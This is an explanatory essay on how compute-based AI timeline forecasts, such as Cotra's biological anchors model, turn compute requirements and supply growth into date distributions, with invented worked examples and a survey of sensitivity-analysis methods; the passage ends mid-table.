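# Why different inputs set the median and the tails of AI timeline forecasts

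## How a compute-based forecast becomes a range of dates

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or impact. A common milestone is *transformative AI* (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows the date, so a careful forecast is a probability distribution, with some chance of arrival in the next few years, more over the next few decades, and some chance of arrival much later or never. People mostly quote the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not.

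Two forecasts can have nearly the same median but very different tails. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, included two such forecasts in a review of ten. In October 2022, the median on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was 2039. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave 2040 as her personal median the same year. But the Metaculus forecast gave a 29% chance of arrival by 2030, while Cotra gave 15%. The gap is larger in the late tail, where the Metaculus forecast reached 90% in 2193 and Cotra's in 2077. These gaps are rough because the two forecasts use somewhat different milestones and Epoch interpolated some of the values, but they are too large for those factors alone to explain.

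Forecasts can differ in this way because different assumptions govern the early, middle and late parts of the distribution. This is easiest to see in compute-based forecasts, which estimate how much computation ("compute") training TAI would take and then when somebody could afford that much.

### Requirement and supply

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, each counted as one FLOP. The totals span so many powers of ten that forecasters measure them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A training run of 10^27 FLOP is 27 OOMs.

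Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to Cotra's earlier work, gives several reasons to focus on compute. Many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them at scale. The gains from training at larger scale have also been fairly regular, and FLOP are easier to count than "data" or "algorithms", which have no standard unit. These reasons don't prove that compute will remain the main bottleneck, a doubt the guide also raises.

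One half of a compute-based model is the *requirement distribution*, the forecaster's probability distribution over how much compute the milestone needs. Its cumulative form, F(x), is the probability that x OOMs or fewer are enough. F rises from near zero, for amounts that are almost certainly too small, towards one, for amounts that are almost certainly enough.

The other half is the *supply curve*, S(t), which is how much compute the largest training run can use at date t. It is the product of the money a developer will spend on the run, the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so forecasters count them as extra compute and call the product *effective compute*. For example, a billion dollars (9 OOMs) at 10^17 FLOP per dollar (17 OOMs) buys 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms have become ten times more efficient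 since the base year, the run counts as 27 OOMs of effective compute. Measured in OOMs, the three factors add, and growth at a constant rate in any of them is a straight line.

One rule joins the halves. Let T be the arrival date. If supply never falls, and if compute is all that stands in the way, the milestone has arrived by date t exactly when supply has reached the requirement, whatever that turns out to be. The probability that the requirement is no greater than S(t) is F(S(t)), and therefore

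P(T ≤ t) = F(S(t)).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that 31 OOMs of compute or fewer would be enough, and expects the largest training run to reach 31 OOMs in 2040. Her forecast is then a 30% chance of arrival by 2040. Her median date is when she expects the largest run to reach the amount of compute that she thinks has a 50% chance of being enough. The same method gives the date for any other probability.

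Counting better algorithms as an addition to supply or as a cut in the requirement gives the same result. The rule treats the supply curve as known, but a forecaster who is unsure about future spending or chip prices can sample many possible curves, compute F(S(t)) for each, and average the results.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also combines investment in training, the price-performance of hardware, algorithmic progress and a compute requirement. It differs mainly in how it estimates the requirement, which it bounds using scaling laws (measured relations between a model's performance and the scale of its training).

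### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra presented the best-known model of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Epoch's staff weighted five explicit timeline models by how much they trusted each one, and gave hers half of the total weight.

Cotra asked in which year one AI project could afford the compute to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model that would have an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution if people ran many copies of it. To estimate the compute required, she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and set up six hypotheses about how much compute it takes to train such a model. They range from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32 to the computation of all nervous systems over the whole of evolution, and the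 medians of those two are about 13 orders of magnitude apart. Cotra gave each hypothesis its own distribution and mixed the six with weights that add up to 90%. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that the true requirement is larger than any of them predicts, and assumed, conservatively by her own account, that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case.

Her requirement refers to the algorithms of 2020. For supply she projected spending, compute prices and algorithmic efficiency from 2025 to 2100, each growing at first and then running into a limit. The limit on algorithmic progress depends on the hypothesis, so the six do not share a single supply curve, and the rule becomes a weighted sum:

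P(T ≤ t) = w₁F₁(S₁(t)) + … + w₆F₆(S₆(t)),

where the weights w add up to 0.9. The remaining tenth contributes nothing before 2100.

Hardly any of the spread in her dates comes from doubt about supply, because the model uses one fixed value for the halving time of compute prices and another for the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research objected that this makes the model overconfident. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes his objection with approval. He seems right on this point, since averaging over fast and slow supply curves would usually put more probability on both very early and very late dates.

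Cotra circulated the report as a draft and warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux". The headline numbers have been stable in other people's accounts, though. Epoch's review and its guide give the same figures, and Rose Hadshar, in a later comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute, puts the chance by 2050 one percentage point lower.

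### Reading dates and probabilities off one curve

Plot the date along the bottom and the probability of arrival by that date up the side, and the forecast becomes a single rising line. These are the points on that line that Epoch published for Cotra's 2020 report:

| Date | Probability that a transformative model is affordable by then | How to describe the point |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | chance of arrival by a close date |
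| 2031 | 10% | 10th percentile date |
| 2050 | 47% | chance of arrival by mid-century |
| 2052 | 50% | median, or 50th percentile date |
| 2100 | 78% | chance of arrival this century |
| after 2100 | 90% | 90th percentile date |

The curve gives the probability of arrival by any date, such as 8% by 2030. It also gives *percentile dates*, the dates at which the probability reaches a given level, such as 10% in 2031. Subtracting one probability from another gives the chance of arrival within a period, so the report put 39% on the years between 2030 and 2050 and 22% on dates after 2100 or no arrival at all.

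These dates estimate when the compute would become affordable, and Cotra used them as a stand-in for the arrival of TAI. Training one giant model is only one possible route to TAI, and having the money for it does not guarantee success. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. She gave 2050 as her median, choosing a round number to avoid suggesting too much precision.

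The *near-term tail* is the early, low-probability part of the distribution. One can summarise it by the 10th percentile date or by the chance of arrival before a close date such as 2030. The *long tail* is the late part, which one can summarise by the 90th percentile date or by the chance of arrival after a distant date such as 2060. When the forecast changes, the 10th and 90th percentiles always stay in the tails, but a fixed date such as 2030 or 2060 may not.

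The same date can fall in the tail of one forecast but not another. Cotra's 2020 report put the probability of arrival before 2030 at 8%, while the forecasting team Samotsvety, in the same Epoch review, put it at 28%. The year 2060 is the 10th percentile date in a model in the review that extrapolates the historical rate of AI insights, but it comes eight years after the median in Cotra's report.

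Over six years, 2030 has moved closer to the middle of the forecast range. Astral Codex Ten says the dates now under discussion for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across the board) range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. It also reports that John Crox put Epoch's measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got AGI in 2030. If that is anywhere near right, Cotra's caution about early dates moved the estimate in the wrong direction, though nobody can score the forecast until AGI arrives.

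Part of the movement comes from the choice of milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the Automated Coder (AC), an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. An AC could exist well before AI has had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so a forecaster's curve for AC should lie to the left of her curve for TAI. In some 2026 forecasts of narrow milestones like AC, 2030 falls in the body of the distribution. Whether 2030 falls in the tail or the body therefore depends on the forecaster and the milestone.

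### Why the curve leans to the right

Cotra's 2020 distribution is skewed toward later dates. The median falls 21 years after the 10th percentile date, and the 90th percentile date falls more than 48 years after the median. The cumulative probability rises by about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and by about 0.6 points a year over the following half-century.

Much of the long late tail comes from slowing growth in compute supply. Suppose the distribution of compute requirements is symmetrical in orders of magnitude (OOMs), with its 10th percentile five OOMs below the median and its 90th percentile five OOMs above. If supply grows by half an OOM a year until it reaches the median, it takes ten years to get there from the 10th percentile. If growth then drops to a fifth of an OOM a year, because spending cannot keep doubling and chips improve more slowly, reaching the 90th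 percentile takes another 25 years. The range of dates therefore has a long late tail even though the distribution of requirements is symmetrical.

Cotra reserved a 10% probability for a compute requirement beyond all six hypotheses, and assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case. Her curve therefore cannot rise above 90% before 2100, however fast supply grows, and the 90th percentile date must fall at the end of the century or later. The curve reaches only 78% by 2100. Of the remaining 22 percentage points, 10 are this reserve and 12 come from cases under the six hypotheses where projected supply in 2100 is still too small.

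The range of dates has a firm limit on the early side but not on the late side. TAI had not arrived when Cotra wrote, so she could give no probability to past dates, and she put the chance that a training run as large as the largest at the time would be enough at roughly zero.

That asymmetry would apply to any forecast, and the others in Epoch AI's review also have a longer tail toward later dates. Samotsvety's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile dates are 2024, 2043 and 2104. A 2022 survey of 738 machine learning researchers gives 2029, 2059 and 2148. These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the asymmetry may come from how Epoch filled gaps in the published forecasts. It fitted a gamma distribution, which always has a longer right tail.

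An average arrival date means little for a curve like Cotra's, because more than a fifth of the probability lies beyond 2100, where her model computes no dates. The average would depend almost entirely on what one assumed about that part. Percentile dates up to the 78th don't depend on that assumption.

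## Why one input can move the median and another the early tail

Changing one assumption in a forecast usually shifts some parts of the probability curve more than others. Faster chip improvement in the 2040s cannot raise the chance that TAI arrives by 2030. Greater uncertainty about how much compute TAI needs can raise that chance considerably without moving the median. A short calculus argument explains this pattern, and an example with invented numbers shows how large the differences can get.

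### How far a percentile date moves

Let t_q be the percentile date for probability q, so that t_0.1 is the 10th percentile date and t_0.5 is the median. Let x_q be the amount of effective compute that the forecaster thinks has probability q of being enough. Since P(T ≤ t) = F(S(t)), the percentile date is the date on which supply reaches that amount:

S(t_q) = x_q.

Now suppose supply also depends on some input θ, such as the growth rate of spending, and raise θ a little. The requirement x_q stays the same, so supply at the new percentile date must still equal x_q. Two effects therefore have to cancel. Raising θ changes supply at the old date, at the rate ∂S/∂θ. Moving the date also changes supply, at the rate ∂S/∂t. Setting their sum to zero gives

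∂S/∂θ + (∂S/∂t)(dt_q/dθ) = 0, and so dt_q/dθ = −(∂S/∂θ)/(∂S/∂t),

with both derivatives taken at t_q. The top of the fraction is how much extra compute the change provides by that date. The bottom is how fast compute is growing at that date anyway. If a change adds half an OOM by 2040, and supply in 2040 grows by a quarter of an OOM a year, a percentile date that fell in 2040 comes forward by about two years.

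If the requirement x_q rises by one OOM, supply takes 1/S′(t_q) more years to reach it, where S′ is the growth rate of supply in OOMs per year. While all three of Cotra's supply inputs are growing, for example, supply rises by roughly 0.4 OOMs a year, so one more OOM adds about two and a half years to her forecast.

This is a special case of a general result. When an input changes, a quantile moves by minus the change in cumulative probability at that point, divided by the probability density there. *Differential Quantile-Based Sensitivity in Discontinuous Models* (2023) proves this for value at risk, which is a quantile of financial losses, and *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2026) proves it for electricity grid reserve requirements. In a compute forecast, the density of the requirement distribution appears in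 both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

The chance of arrival by a fixed date t changes by f(S(t)) × ∂S/∂θ per unit change in an input θ, where S(t) is the compute supply at t and f is the density of the requirement distribution. The density does not cancel here, as it does when calculating the shift in a percentile date. The change in the chance by 2030 therefore depends on how much extra compute the input provides by 2030 and on how much probability the forecaster puts on requirements close to the 2030 supply. An input can move a percentile date by years but a fixed-date probability by only a percentage point or two, or the reverse.

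### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The example starts in January 2027, with today's largest training run set at zero OOMs. The requirement has a normal distribution with a mean of 8 OOMs and a standard deviation of 4. Supply grows by 1 OOM a year for five years, then by 0.25 OOMs a year indefinitely.

Supply reaches 5 OOMs at the start of 2032. The remaining 3 OOMs to the mean requirement of 8 take 12 years at the slow rate, so the median arrival date is January 2044, 17 years away. In January 2030 supply is at 3 OOMs, 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, so under a normal distribution the chance of arrival by then is 10.6%. The 10th percentile requirement is about 2.9 OOMs, which supply reaches after 2.9 years, near the end of 2029. In January 2060, after 33 years, supply is at 12 OOMs, one standard deviation above the mean, which leaves a 15.9% chance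 of later arrival. The 90th percentile requirement is 13.1 OOMs, which supply reaches after 37.5 years.

Cotra's requirement distribution spans more than 20 OOMs, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out, so a standard deviation of 4 OOMs is less extreme than it sounds. The normal distribution also puts 2.3% of its probability below zero, on requirements that today's largest run would already meet. A careful forecaster would cut that part off and rescale the rest, and Cotra made a similar adjustment. Doing so here would lower the chance by 2030 to 8.5% and make the median about half a year later. Leaving it in keeps the arithmetic simple.

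Each row below changes one input and leaves the others at the baseline.

| Change to one input | Median, in years from January 2027 | Chance by January 2030 | Chance after January 2060, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 17 (2044) | 10.6% | 15.9% |
| Standard deviation of the requirement 5, not 4 | 17 (2044) | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| Mean requirement 7 OOMs, not 8 | 13 (2040) | 15.9% | 10.6% |
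| Late growth 0.5 OOMs a year, not 0.25 | 11 (2038) | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Fast phase of 7 years, not 5 | 11 (2038) | 10.6% | 8.5% |
| Early growth 1.3 OOMs a year, not 1 | 11 (2038) | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Ceiling of 10 OOMs on supply | 17 (2044) | 10.6% | 30.9% |

Three of the changes bring the median forward to 2038 but affect the tails differently. One of them nearly eliminates the chance of arrival after 2060, and only one raises the chance of arrival by 2030. Two other changes leave the median at exactly 2044 but add between 5 and 15 percentage points to the long tail.

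### Inputs that have not begun to act

Changing late growth, the length of the fast phase or the ceiling leaves the chance by 2030 at 10.6%, because none of them changes supply before 2032 and ∂S/∂θ is therefore zero for every earlier date. Errors in all three would not make a forecast's near-term tail less accurate.

The inputs differ in how much supply they add after they take effect. Doubling late growth halves the time supply needs to cover the last 3 OOMs to the median requirement, from 12 years to 6. By January 2060, the faster rate has run for 28 years and added 7 OOMs more than the slower rate would have. Supply is then at 19 OOMs, which is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean requirement, and there is hardly any probability that the requirement is higher than that.

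Extending the fast phase by two years instead raises supply by a fixed 1.5 OOMs, because supply grows by 1 OOM a year in those two years rather than 0.25. At the slow rate, adding 1.5 OOMs takes six years, so the median also comes forward to 2038. But in 2060 supply is still only 1.5 OOMs above the baseline, and 8.5% of the probability lies beyond the supply available by then.

The ceiling starts to bind in January 2052, when supply reaches 10 OOMs. That is eight years after the median, so the median does not move. The later part of the distribution changes a lot, because 30.9% of the probability lies on requirements above 10 OOMs, which supply never reaches. On these assumptions, the 60th percentile date stays at about 21 years, and there is no 70th percentile date.

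### Errors in growth rates add up

Raising early growth from 1 to 1.3 OOMs a year adds 0.9 OOMs by January 2030, which lifts the chance by 2030 to 15.3%. By January 2032 it has added 1.5 OOMs, as much as two more years of fast growth would add. The two supply curves are identical from January 2034 onward, so those rows share a median and a long tail.

A faster start moves the median by six years but the 10th percentile date by only about eight months, from 2.9 years to 2.2. Both shifts come from the same formula. At the 10th percentile date, the higher rate has added less than 0.9 OOMs, and supply is growing by more than an OOM every year. By the median, it has added 1.5 OOMs, and supply is growing so slowly that each OOM takes four years. Measured in years, early growth mainly affects the median, but in percentage points it is also one of the few inputs here that move the near-term tail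 at all.

An error in a growth rate has more time to compound at later dates, and there is good historical evidence on how quickly this happens. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple extrapolations of cost on 53 technologies, among them transistors and memory chips. They placed themselves at a date in the past, estimated each technology's rate of improvement from the preceding years, and compared the extrapolation with what happened next. Their error at τ years ahead has two parts:

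error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the yearly shocks,

where μ is the true rate and μ̂ is the estimate. If m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate, the expected squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from the shocks, and the squared term comes from having the growth rate slightly wrong.

With m = 5, which Farmer and Lafond used for most of their tests, the two terms are equal at five years. At twenty years the squared term is four times as large as the other, and the typical error is about three times the error at five years. These figures are for the cost of a technology, so they apply to the hardware part of supply but not directly to how long companies will keep raising their spending, which is probably harder to predict.

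A forecaster who is unsure of a growth rate can average over several. Suppose late growth in the invented example is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4 OOMs a year, which averages to the baseline's 0.25. The chance of arrival by 2030 stays at 10.6%, and the median stays at 17 years because in that year the fast supply curve is as far above the mean requirement as the slow one is below it. But the chance of arrival after 2060 rises from 15.9% to 27%. In the slow case, supply has not reached the mean requirement by 2060, and the fast case can't offset this because its chance of late arrival is already close to zero.

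Hobbhahn and the *Comment* both object to Cotra's fixed supply inputs. A reader replied to the *Comment* that allowing for uncertainty in these inputs should raise one's chance of TAI by 2030. In the invented example, uncertainty about early growth does raise it, but only slightly. If early growth is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.3, the chance by 2030 rises from 10.6% to 11.1%. Uncertainty about late growth doesn't change the 2030 figure. Unless the uncertainty is large and concerns the next few years, most of the added spread goes into the long tail.

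### Slow supply makes each order of magnitude expensive

Lowering the mean requirement from 8 OOMs to 7 lowers every percentile of the requirement by one OOM. The 10th percentile date moves one year earlier, because supply is growing by 1 OOM a year at that point. The median and 90th percentile dates each move four years earlier. The probabilities in that row happen to be the baseline's two figures swapped, because supply in 2030 was 5 OOMs short of the mean and is now 4 short, while supply in 2060 was 4 OOMs past the mean and is now 5 past.

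In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found the same effect in a model built on real data. The model's milestones are time horizons, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR of the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes with a given reliability. They argued that horizons grow in proportion to compute, and applied OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth continues at about its past pace until 2028 and then slows.

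On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, the date becomes 2033. For month-long tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the longer delay to the harder milestone being further away, so that a larger share of the progress toward it happens after growth slows. When they assumed diminishing returns to extra compute, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven, because each step then needs more compute than the one before.

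Their dates depend on a projection from 2025 and on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out AI systems speeding up their own development. The proportional relationship between compute and horizons is based partly on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The order of the delays is more reliable than their lengths, because it depends only on growth slowing before the harder milestones arrive.

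Slow growth also makes it hard to become more certain about late dates. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast for the Automated Coder. The project replied that it should on average, but not if the data pointed to later arrival. In that case the uncertainty "gets smeared out over more years in the right tail", partly because compute and the human workforce grow more slowly in later years. In the invented example, an uncertainty of one OOM in the requirement means one year of uncertainty if arrival is near and four years if it is far off.

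### Spread moves the tails

Widening the standard deviation from 4 OOMs to 5 does not change the median, because the middle of a symmetrical distribution does not depend on its width. The 10th percentile requirement falls by 1.3 OOMs and the 90th rises by 1.3. These equal shifts move the dates by different amounts because supply grows more slowly in later years. The 10th percentile date moves 1.3 years earlier, from 2.9 years to 1.6, and the 90th moves about five years later, from 37.5 to 42.6.

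Doubt about the requirement is the only input in the table that raises both the chance of arrival by 2030 and the chance of arrival after 2060. Each rises by 5.3 percentage points. The chance of arrival by 2030 starts lower, so it grows by half, while the chance of arrival after 2060 grows by a third.

Forecasters sometimes adjust the tails by hand without moving the median. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides, because he was unsure whether his own view should be more or less bullish than the model's forecast. He ended with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

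His colleague Eli Lifland also pushed back the model's median date for an Automated Coder, from late 2030 with his parameters to mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. That moved the median by about a year and a half, but he moved the 90th percentile by 23 years, from 2062 to 2085. Part of the difference between these shifts may be deliberate, because he has more reason to distrust a model the further it runs. But slow growth alone would produce a difference of this kind, since any allowance for a harder problem adds more years to the later dates.

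Widening a forecast leaves the median unchanged only if the extra width is the same on both sides. Cotra's 10% reserve for larger requirements widens only one side. Adding such a reserve to the invented forecast, and treating it as "never", raises the chance after 2060 from 15.9% to 24.3%. A forecaster might describe this change as adding uncertainty, but it also moves the median a little over two years later and lowers the chance by 2030 to 9.5%.

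### Where the rule breaks down

The formula gives a slope, so it is accurate only for small changes. At the baseline median, it predicts that each extra 0.01 OOMs a year of late growth brings the date forward by about half a year, which is nearly right. For the full jump from 0.25 to 0.5 OOMs a year, it would predict a shift of 12 years. The true shift is 6 years, because each further increase in growth saves less time than the one before.

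The formula also needs a smooth curve. *Conditional Expectation as Quantile Derivative* contains an early version of the general proof, and much of the work there is checking smoothness conditions. The invented supply curve has a kink in January 2032, when growth drops from 1 OOM a year to 0.25. The chance of arrival by that date is 22.7%. At that percentile, lowering the requirement by one OOM brings arrival forward by one year, while raising it by one OOM delays arrival by four, so no single slope describes both changes.

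A ceiling on supply is a bigger problem, because the formula divides by zero once supply stops growing. The median is 17 years whether the ceiling is 10 OOMs or 8. With a ceiling of 7.9 there is no median, since supply never reaches the amount of compute that has an even chance of being enough. A forecaster who lowered the ceiling only from 10 OOMs to 9.5 would conclude that it has no effect on the median, which is true only for ceilings of 8 or higher.

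The more important exception arises when the median falls in the fast phase. Everything above about late growth and the length of the fast phase assumed that it falls in the slow phase. If the fast phase instead lasts ten years, until January 2037, and the other inputs stay the same, supply reaches the mean requirement after eight years, in January 2035, while supply is still growing quickly.

| Change to one input | Median with a 5-year fast phase | Median with a 10-year fast phase | Chance after 2060, or never, with a 10-year fast phase |
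|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 years | 8 years | 2.6% |
| Standard deviation 5, not 4 | 17 | 8 | 6.1% |
| Mean requirement 7 OOMs, not 8 | 13 | 7 | 1.4% |
| Late growth 0.5, not 0.25 | 11 | 8 | under 0.1% |
| Fast phase two years longer | 11 | 8 | 1.0% |
| Early growth 1.3, not 1 | 11 | 6.2 | 0.4% |
| Ceiling of 10 OOMs | 17 | 8 | 30.9% |

Late growth and the length of the fast phase each moved the median by six years before, but now, like the ceiling, they affect only the long tail. Early growth and the mean requirement still affect the median, but an extra OOM of requirement now delays it by one year instead of four. With the ceiling in place, the same forecast has a median of 2035 and a nearly one in three chance that the milestone never arrives.

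In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa started with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency growing 5-fold, which together add about 1.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. He assumed that compute growth falls to 2-fold in 2030 and then slides to 1.25-fold by 2058. His median for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is 2032, when compute in his model is still almost doubling each year. Most of the assumed slowdown comes after that median, so it can only affect the slower runs. The inputs that delayed his median most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more effective compute it takes to automate a larger share of the work, which acts much like a compute requirement.

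Kwa did not give the path of compute its own range, so his results do not measure the effect of an earlier slowdown. The AI Futures Project came closer to measuring it by comparing its December 2025 model with one version of its previous model, both run on median parameters. The newer model put a "superhuman coder" (an AI that matches a company's best programmers but works much faster and in many copies) at the end of 2031, about five years later than the older one. The project attributed about one of those years to slower projected growth in compute and staff.

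A median can also move from the slow phase into the fast one when forecasters update their inputs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that newer trend data move the central estimates of compute-based models from 2040 to around 2030. The review appears to rely on the same analysis by John Crox that Astral Codex Ten cites, so the two count as one piece of evidence. If the update is right, a slowdown in the mid-2030s would come too late to affect the new median, though it would have delayed the old one.

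## How to measure an input's effect on each part of the distribution

The tables for the invented forecast change one input at a time, by hand-picked amounts. They can't be used to rank the inputs, because an input's importance also depends on how unsure the forecaster is about it. A *sensitivity analysis* measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change, and it can account for the forecaster's uncertainty if every input has a probability distribution.

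This example keeps the invented requirement, with its mean of 8 OOMs, and makes both growth rates uncertain at once. Early growth is 0.7 or 1.3 OOMs a year and growth after 2032 is 0.1 or 0.4, with equal odds in both cases, and all three inputs are independent. This gives four equally likely supply curves, few enough to calculate the results without simulation. The results are close to those from varying each rate alone, with a median of January 2044, an 11.1% chance of arrival by January 2030 and a 27.3% chance of arrival after January 2060.

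### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to move one input, hold the others at their central values and plot the new median date, as Thomas Kwa did for his METR model. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes changing one factor at a time as the most popular practice in the literature. This method takes little computation, its results are easy to read, and it misses little when the inputs' effects add up.

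Changing one input while holding the others fixed goes wrong when the effect of one input depends on another. If the invented requirement is fixed at 8 OOMs, supply in January 2030 is 2.1 OOMs with slow early growth and 3.9 OOMs with fast early growth. Both are far too low, so early growth seems to have no effect on arrival by 2030. But if the requirement can vary, the chance of arrival by 2030 is 7.0% with slow growth and 15.3% with fast growth. This is why Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, insist that inputs must be free to vary over their whole range.

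The gap widens as a model gets more inputs. Saltelli (2016) calculates that a one-at-a-time test of ten inputs leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. If the possible values form a ten-dimensional cube, all the test points lie inside the largest ball that fits in it, and that ball fills only 0.25% of the cube. With three inputs the ball fills about half the cube, so the problem is much milder for small models.

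### Shares of the variance

Variance-based methods let all the inputs vary together and ask how much of the spread in the output comes from each. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

Sᵢ = Var(E[T | Xᵢ]) / Var(T).

Here T is the arrival date and Xᵢ is the input. To compute the index, we average the date over everything else at each value of Xᵢ, then divide the variance of those averages by the total variance of the date. In the invented forecast, the average wait is 40.6 years if late growth is slow and 13.5 years if it is fast. The variance of those two averages is 183, and the total variance is 827, so late growth has an index of 22%.

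The total-order index adds every interaction that involves the input to its first-order index. If the first-order indices sum to one, there are no interactions. In *sensobol*, a guide to software for these calculations, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) say that this is rare in real models. They also warn that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when the output is highly skewed.

Arrival times are highly skewed, with an average of 27 years, ten years more than the median. Variance depends on each run's squared distance from the average, so the 27% of runs that arrive after January 2060 produce 74% of the variance, while the runs that arrive by January 2030 produce about 9%. Inputs that act late therefore get large indices. Late growth has an index of 22% and early growth 7%, although late growth cannot affect the chance of arrival by 2030.

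A forecast that gives some probability to "never" has no average date and no variance to divide up. The method therefore doesn't work for the invented forecast with a 10-OOM ceiling, or for Cotra's, which doesn't specify dates after 2100.

### Replacing variance with the loss that defines a percentile

*New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast* (Fort, Klein and Rachdi, 2013) starts from the fact that a mean and an extreme percentile can depend on very different inputs. The mean is the guess that minimises the average squared error, and the variance is that minimum. The paper replaces the squared error with other loss functions, each of which defines another feature of the distribution.

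For the percentile at level α, the loss from guessing θ when the true date is T is

ψ(T, θ) = (T − θ)(α − 1 if T ≤ θ, or α if T > θ).

With α = 0.1, a guess that is a year too early costs 0.1, and a guess that is a year too late costs 0.9. The guess with the lowest average cost is the 10th percentile date. The quantile-oriented index is the fraction by which that lowest cost falls, on average, when the forecaster learns the value of one input:

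Sᵢ(α) = 1 − E[min over θ of E(ψ | Xᵢ)] / (min over θ of E(ψ)).

Fort and colleagues tested the percentile-specific index on one exponential random variable minus another with the same distribution. Each variable has a Sobol index of 50%. By their formulas, the subtracted variable has an index of 64% at the 10th percentile and the other has 12%, and these figures swap at the 90th percentile. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps (2021) showed in *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* that when the output is a weighted sum of normal inputs, each input has the same index at every percentile. In a compute forecast, the ranking of inputs can change between percentiles because the date is not a simple sum of the inputs. Slower supply growth stretches the late dates.

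In the invented forecast, late growth has an index of zero at the 10th percentile and 36% at the 90th. The long tail still affects the index at the 10th percentile. About two thirds of the minimum loss there comes from runs in which AI arrives after 2060, because each is decades later than the best guess and every year adds 0.1 to the loss. This makes early growth look almost irrelevant, with an index under 1%. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, also object that quantile indices are difficult to estimate and harder to interpret than the sensitivity of an event.

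### Aiming at an event

*Target sensitivity analysis* measures how much each input affects whether a chosen event happens. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, use the example of a river with a dyke. Target analysis measures how much each input affects whether a flood occurs, whereas an ordinary analysis measures its effect on the water level. In a timeline forecast, the event could be arrival before 2030.

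Replace the date with a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then apply the Sobol formula. If the event has probability p, the index is

Sᵢ = Var(P(event | Xᵢ)) / (p(1 − p)).

For arrival by 2030, early growth moves the probability 4.1 percentage points either side of 11.1%. Squaring 0.041 and dividing by 0.111 × 0.889 gives an index of about 2%. The index is 79% for the requirement and zero for late growth. A run that misses 2030 counts as a miss however late it is, so the gap between 2060 and 2200 no longer matters, and the method can also handle runs in which AI never arrives.

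### Sorting the runs into early and late

In Monte Carlo filtering, the forecaster simulates many runs, splits them by whether the event happened, and compares the inputs of the two groups. Raguet and Marrel trace the idea to a 1980 environmental science paper by Spear and Hornberger. *Approach to the preliminary analysis of environmental systems* applies the method to an inlet in Western Australia overloaded with nutrients, sorting runs by whether they show the behaviour under study.

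The usual comparison is the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of an input in the two groups:

Dᵢ = max over x of |F(x | event) − F(x | no event)|.

The distance between the two groups' distributions is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. In the invented forecast, 69% of the runs that arrive by 2030 had fast early growth, compared with 48% of the others, so the distance is 0.21.

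Filtering needs only one batch of simulations, and anyone with the saved runs can repeat it for a different date. The AI Futures Project has used a similar filter on its own model. Filtering works badly for rare events. If a model gives a 1% chance of arrival by some date, a thousand runs leave about ten in the early group. Filtering can also miss interactions, as Spear and Hornberger themselves pointed out. If a milestone arrives early only when two inputs are both high or both low, each input on its own could look the same in both groups.

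### How the ranking changes with the target

The table applies all four methods to the invented forecast. The indices are percentages, and the filtering distances run from 0 to 1.

| What the method measures | Requirement | Early growth | Late growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the date (Sobol) | 50% | 7% | 22% |
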